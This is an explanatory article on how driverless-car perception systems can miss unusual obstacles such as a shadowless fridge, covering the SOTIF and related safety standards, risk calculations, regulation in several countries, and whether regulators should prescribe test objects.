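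*Fail2Drive* bans developers from training on its routes and objects but publishes both, so the ban depends on developers' honesty. It also allows networks already trained on huge general image collections, so keeping a list of household test objects secret doesn't guarantee that they are new to the network. Crushed, wrapped or home-made objects are safer choices, as are ordinary objects in odd positions.

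Replacing every object after every release would be expensive, particularly on a track. But a tester can publish the method and the categories, such as "low, pale objects without a visible shadow", and withhold only the objects. Developers then know what kinds of objects to prepare for without knowing which ones the test will use. Used objects can go into a permanent set that every later release must still detect, but the 299 objects that support a claim about new obstacles must be new.

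## What do safety standards, regulators and rating bodies require?

A manufacturer's freedom to skip tests with edited images, track runs or withheld objects before release depends on where it sells the car. Standards bodies publish methods for showing that a car is safe, but these are voluntary unless a law refers to them. Regulators decide whether a car may go on the road. Rating bodies such as Euro NCAP, which tests new cars in Europe, have no legal power, but buyers read their scores.

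### Why the standard for broken parts doesn't help

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics, deals with malfunctions. Engineers work out what would happen if a part failed, for example if a camera kept sending the same image, and design the car so that such failures are very unlikely or do no harm. When MonoDepth showed flat road in place of a fridge, no part had failed. The image was fine and the computer did every calculation correctly.

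The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards of this kind. ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make a car deviate from it (ISO, 2022, introduction). ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough.

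ISO argues that the weaknesses of a badly trained network need their own countermeasures, though it concedes that engineers could simply call such a network faulty. ISO's position seems right, because a second computer protects against a broken chip, but if both computers ran MonoDepth, both would miss the fridge.

ISO 21448 traces harm through a chain of causes. For the fridge, the chain looks like this:

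1. A pale fridge with no visible contact shadow lies in the lane. This is the triggering condition.
2. The depth network depends on a dark lower edge. ISO calls such a limit a performance insufficiency.
3. The depth map shows flat road, which is an output insufficiency.
4. No other part of the system detects the fridge, so the car keeps its speed. This is the hazardous behaviour.
5. The car hits the fridge, and nobody intervenes in time to prevent harm.

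If the car has no other way to detect the fridge, the depth network's weakness is enough to cause step 4. In a car with lidar, step 4 happens only if the lidar software misses the fridge too. Step 5 depends on who is supervising. ISO counts a driver who falls asleep while using driver assistance as foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer can't assume that an alert driver will brake.

The standard also covers gaps in the specification, the description of what the car is supposed to do. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that nobody included. Similarly, if a car detects every cone at a closed lane but drives between them, engineers may never have specified that a row of cones closes a lane. By contrast, a network that misses a fridge or misjudges its distance has a performance insufficiency.

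### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A 2021 draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, labels known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown ones Area 3.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the network detects a fridge with a dark shadow | Area 2: tests have shown that it misses a fridge without one |
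| Unknown | Area 4: it would detect a piano, but nobody has tried | Area 3: it would miss some other object, but nobody has tried |

The aim is to move scenarios out of Area 3 by finding them, and then out of Area 2 by fixing the system. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a software vendor's guide, prioritizes turning unknown hazards into known ones. Van Dijk and de Croon uncovered such hazards in MonoDepth in 2019.

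The same object can fall in different areas for different systems. A fridge without a shadow belongs in Area 2 for MonoDepth but in Area 1 for DPT, at least in the picture that Mortimer tested. For a manufacturer that has never run the test, it is in Area 3 or 4, even if many papers describe the failure. A software update can also move a scenario back into Area 2.

Nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, which are both unknown and unsafe. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADS & AD*, from the industry standards group ASAM, describes the goal as showing that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown and unsafe ones. For obstacles, the rate at which a fleet meets new kinds, multiplied by the share it fails to detect, would measure that likelihood.

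### From a missing shadow to a release decision

Under ISO 21448, engineers first look for conditions that might cause each component to perform inadequately. For a depth network, they could list the cues it may rely on, such as the contact shadow, and ask what removes each one. At this stage, a missing shadow is a "potential" triggering condition. It is confirmed if matched images or track runs show that the network misses objects because of it.

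The manufacturer must also choose an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable, and validation targets, which are test results that would show the car meets that criterion. ISO's examples include a limit of one accident per X kilometres, but they don't give a value for X.

Suppose a manufacturer tolerates one collision with an unusual obstacle per 100 million miles. If its cars meet one such obstacle per million miles, and every miss causes a collision, they may miss 1% of them. Suppose also that 2% of the obstacles have no visible shadow, and that the cars miss 0.4% of the rest. The tolerable miss rate $m$ for shadowless objects then follows from

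$$0.02\,m + 0.98 \times 0.004 = 0.01$$

which gives about 30%. The car could miss almost a third of shadowless objects and still meet the criterion. Detecting just nine new ones in a row would be enough to show this with 95% confidence. If the manufacturer instead applied the 1% limit to shadowless objects separately, it would need 299.

Both choices are compatible with ISO 21448, which contains methods but no limits of this sort. That flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers everything from lane keeping to robotaxis. But outsiders can learn little about a car from the fact that its manufacturer followed the standard unless the manufacturer also publishes its criteria.

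If the car fails its criterion, the manufacturer can improve the system, restrict it or have it hand control to a driver. Improvements could include more training images or a lidar. A lower top speed would be a restriction. Tesla restricted its Austin robotaxis to shorter hours because of low-contrast obstacles. Handing over control helps only if the car detects that something is wrong.

The engineers then evaluate known scenarios and search for unknown ones before recommending whether to release the car. After release, they monitor it on the road. The 2022 edition added this monitoring stage, which matters because a shadow test based on too low a share of shadowless objects could seem adequate until the fleet encounters more of them.

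### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the safety organization Underwriters Laboratories, is a standard for the safety case of an autonomous vehicle. Koopman was its principal author. A safety case under UL 4600 consists of claims, arguments that connect each claim to smaller claims, and evidence for the smallest ones. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that the manufacturer must consider. It requires an independent assessment but doesn't set a driving test or a pass mark.

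It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds after release. For the claim that a camera system detects debris in time, an indicator might be how often the system misses an object that lidar detects within the stopping distance. A rise in that number would weaken the claim even if no crash had occurred.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. Its main addition for this problem is that developers must specify their data as well as their software. For example, a manufacturer might require 500 test objects without a visible contact shadow, spread over several distances and road surfaces, which an assessor could check by counting. But a manufacturer that had never heard of the 2019 experiments could write careful requirements for weather, road type and object class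 and still omit shadows.

### A safety case for "obstacles of any kind"

No set of tests can prove a safety-case claim that "the car detects obstacles of any kind in its path", and a single missed obstacle would disprove it. A more useful claim would state a minimum obstacle size, a maximum speed and a tolerable miss rate, and would include objects that hang low enough for the car to hit. At least five things would have to be true for that claim to hold.

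| What must be true | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers every obstacle worth stopping for | Road recordings, debris statistics, objects grouped by the cues they lack | Recordings leave out objects that the system missed |
| At least one sensor and its software detect each obstacle in time | Matched images, track runs, counts of obstacles that both camera and lidar miss | Joint misses are rare, so tests contain few of them |
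| The estimated distance is close enough | Track runs with independent measurement, on slopes and under braking | Testers try only a few slopes and camera angles |
| No later step discards the detection | Logs that follow each detection to the planning system | Developers tune filters to reduce false alarms |
| All this remains true after release | Comparisons between sensors on the road, repeat tests after each update | A miss without a crash may leave no record |

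If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five rows, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%, or as high as 95% if the same mistakes would undermine every row. The overall case can therefore be fairly weak even when the evidence for each row is fairly good.

The row on detection is probably the hardest to support. A manufacturer can write a better specification or measure distances on more slopes, but it needs a very large number of unusual objects to estimate how often all its sensors miss the same one. An assessor should ask for the count of these joint misses as well as each sensor's own miss rate.

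Even if fully proven, this claim would show only that the car detects objects. The safety case also needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, about how the car responds to them. Waymo's car had detected the utility pole it hit, but its software gave the pole a low damage score.

### The law in late 2026

Whether anyone outside the company has to test a driverless car with unusual obstacles depends on the country.

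| Rules | Who approves the car | Must an outsider test it with unusual obstacles first? |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation, not yet in force | A national authority | It must do some testing, but apparently not with a fixed list of objects |
| European Union | A national authority | Yes, with at least one type of object, where relevant |
| Britain | The government | Not under the act itself |
| United States | Nobody at federal level, because the manufacturer certifies its own car | No |
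| China | Government ministries or local authorities | With common obstacles such as traffic cones, but not clearly with unusual ones |

All of this concerns automated driving systems. For driver assistance, the corresponding UN rule, as published on EUR-Lex, leaves the driver responsible for control because such systems "assist the driver but never replace the driver". The driver is therefore legally responsible for noticing an obstacle the system misses, such as a fridge.

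### The UN regulation

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two forms because two international agreements govern vehicle regulation. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, under which each country has to turn a global regulation into its own law. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that both countries endorsed the new rules, but endorsement alone does not bind manufacturers in either country.

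The version for the 1958 agreement will probably become UN Regulation No. 185. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

It requires a safety case, an audited safety management system and reports of serious events after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The site's summary of the draft guidance also lists confirmatory testing, in which an authority runs its own tests to check the manufacturer's evidence.

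Much will therefore depend on which objects an authority chooses. One authority might test with a pale mattress and another with only a foam car, yet other countries would recognize both approvals. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and motorsport, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### The European Union's dustbin

EU law is the most specific about which objects a car must detect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a driverless car to detect and respond to debris and lost cargo. Its definition of operational safety covers missed detections and disturbances from sunlight and shadows, so it includes the missing-shadow failure.

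Before approval, an authority must carry out or witness a set of physical tests, and simulation cannot replace them. In one test, the car must avoid "one or more different types of unpassable objects" at speeds up to its maximum, where such objects are relevant to its operational design domain. The regulation's examples are a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or scooter, a fallen traffic sign and a ball. In another, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The authority chooses the test parameters and must also check some scenarios that are critical for detection, such as an object that is difficult to detect.

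Testing both kinds of object is sensible, because a car that braked hard for everything would pass the dustbin test. In town, though, a car that can't tell a manhole lid from a metal sign could still stay within the limit and pass by braking at just under 5 m/s² for both. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay, it would stop in about 26 m, only 3 m more than at 6 m/s².

However, the minimum is low. One dustbin could satisfy the wording, and it's an easy object because it is tall and usually has a dark gap or shadow at its base. A fallen sign is a better test of the missing-shadow failure because it lies flat and may cast hardly any shadow. If an authority tried each of the four examples once, a very bad system that misses half of all such objects would still pass about 6% of the time, and a mediocre one that misses a tenth would pass about 66% of the time.

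The rest of the assessment matters more. The manufacturer must show that its car does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A car that hits more debris than human drivers do can't make up for it by avoiding more rear-end crashes. The regulation suggests an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may use another measure. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. A manufacturer would need about 750 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars meet this limit, which is far more than any robotaxi fleet has driven.

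The manufacturer writes most of this evidence itself, and authorities make spot checks. The company keeps the most sensitive analysis, which authorities can inspect but is not made public. Assessors must be competent in both ISO 26262 and the earlier version of ISO 21448, which gives those voluntary standards some legal weight.

The list of events the car must record includes detected collisions and the start of an emergency manoeuvre, but not what the perception system detected. A car that drives past a fridge without detecting it would not start an emergency manoeuvre, so the required record would contain nothing about the miss.

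The regulation covers fixed routes, defined areas and automated parking, and it limits a manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers for automated parking only. It also added a test with the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, so the term refers to a small person, not debris.

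The parking test does place the object at up to eight kinds of location, including the top and bottom of ramps. Ramps are useful for testing camera systems because the contact-point formula assumes a flat road. But the error is small at the locations the regulation names. If an object stands 1 m up a ramp with a 10% slope and the camera is 1.5 m above the flat floor, the formula overestimates the object's distance by only 7%.

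### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, lets the government authorize a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. The government must write safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Such a driver would stop for a fridge in the road, so a car that regularly failed to detect one should not meet the standard. The act doesn't prescribe a test for detecting objects and leaves the details to regulations and guidance. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

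The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. They could ask whether a car missed an obstacle, misjudged its distance or responded wrongly. American crash reports seldom include this information.

China has no single national law for driverless cars. In November 2023, four government bodies opened a pilot scheme for approving cars with higher levels of automation, and in December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions. Cities issue their own robotaxi permits. Since 2021, national rules for road trials have required an outside organization to test a car's functions, including its response to obstacles, before the car reaches public roads. However, the standard obstacles are things like traffic cones, which any developer will have in its training data.

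### The United States and the Cybercab

No federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale in the United States. NHTSA sets performance standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency can investigate afterwards, as NHTSA explains in its announcement of an audit of Tesla's Cybercab. No federal standard requires a driverless car to detect unusual obstacles, so Tesla did not have to certify that the Cybercab can do so. States can add their own conditions, such as the permits California requires for robotaxis.

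NHTSA began auditing Tesla's certification of the Cybercab on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla started commercial service with the car in Austin. The agency estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. It wants to know how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply to a car without pedals, a steering wheel or mirrors. *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026) describes the agency as unconvinced by Tesla's self-certification.

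The audit's outcome will matter a great deal to Tesla, but it won't show whether the Cybercab can detect a chain. A car could fail for lack of a brake pedal despite having excellent perception, or pass despite being unable to detect pale objects. The eight sets of rules that NHTSA is rewriting include those on brake pedals, wipers, lights and mirrors. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that Tesla and the government both want to remove barriers to cars like the Cybercab, but may disagree about how quickly.

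The remaining checks are crash reporting, defect investigations and recalls, all of which come after release. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous crash reports filed several months or more after the crashes. A June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of dangerous gaps in the agency's data. A manufacturer that expects investigations, recalls and lawsuits still has good reason to test thoroughly, and self-certification lets a useful technology reach the road sooner. But these checks can reveal a failure only after somebody has encountered the obstacle on the road.

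### What official braking tests use as targets

The best-known official obstacle tests are for automatic emergency braking, which stops an ordinary car when its driver doesn't. NHTSA issued the US standard, FMVSS 127, in 2024 and set a deadline of September 2029 for nearly all new light vehicles to comply. The standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Euro NCAP and IIHS run similar tests for their ratings.

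| Test | Targets | Beyond cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Car, adult and child pedestrians | A steel plate on the road and a gap between parked cars, both to check for false braking |
| Euro NCAP | Car, adult and child pedestrians, cyclist, motorcyclist | None among its standard targets |
| IIHS | Car, motorcycle, adult and child pedestrians | A lorry's trailer, for the collision warning only |

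None of these tests requires a car to stop for debris, an animal or a hanging chain. The steel plate is the only loose object, and a car passes that test by not braking. This is understandable, because the tests concentrate on the collisions that kill and injure most people, and standard targets make results comparable between laboratories. A realistic foam car has most of the features that a network learned from real cars, probably including a dark area under the bumper. A top score is therefore almost no evidence of how the tested car would respond to an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a fridge in the road.

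Rating bodies can change their test targets. When IIHS made its automatic braking test harder in 2023, it added a large trailer, which automatic braking has long had trouble with. But such trailers are a common sight on American roads rather than an unusual obstacle.

### Should regulators prescribe the objects?

The main argument for prescribing test objects is that the results are easy to check. Anyone can understand "the car stopped for a dustbin at 50 km/h", and another laboratory can repeat the test. A safety case may run to thousands of pages of evidence that the manufacturer selected, and only a very good assessor would notice that it doesn't cover shadows. A short list of objects also sets a minimum that every car must meet, whatever the manufacturer argues.

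Manufacturers do design for the test, however. After IIHS began crashing the driver's side front corner of cars into a barrier in 2012, several companies strengthened that side more than the other. In 2016, IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Designing for the test is even easier with a neural network, since developers can train it on thousands of pictures of the test object. IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side test, but a regulator can't add a test for every object that might fall off a lorry. Keeping the test objects secret, or changing them regularly, would reduce the problem.

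Another worry is that fixed rules keep manufacturers from changing their designs. Federal standards, for example, were written for cars with human drivers, pedals and mirrors, which is a problem for the Cybercab, and NHTSA needs years of rulemaking to change them. This objection is weaker for obstacle tests, because a rule that a car must stop for a dustbin leaves the manufacturer free to choose the sensors and neural network. The list of test objects can still go out of date, and a foam target made for current radar may not suit later models.

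Safety cases and object tests also fail in different ways. A safety case can cover a hazard that no regulator has thought of, such as a missing contact shadow, but it leaves out any weakness that the manufacturer overlooked or preferred not to mention. An object test can expose those weaknesses if the authority picks a suitable object. EU law requires both, and its main shortcoming is that a single easy object can meet the minimum. Under the existing wording, an authority could already set a harder test by testing with a pale, flat-bottomed object on an overcast day.
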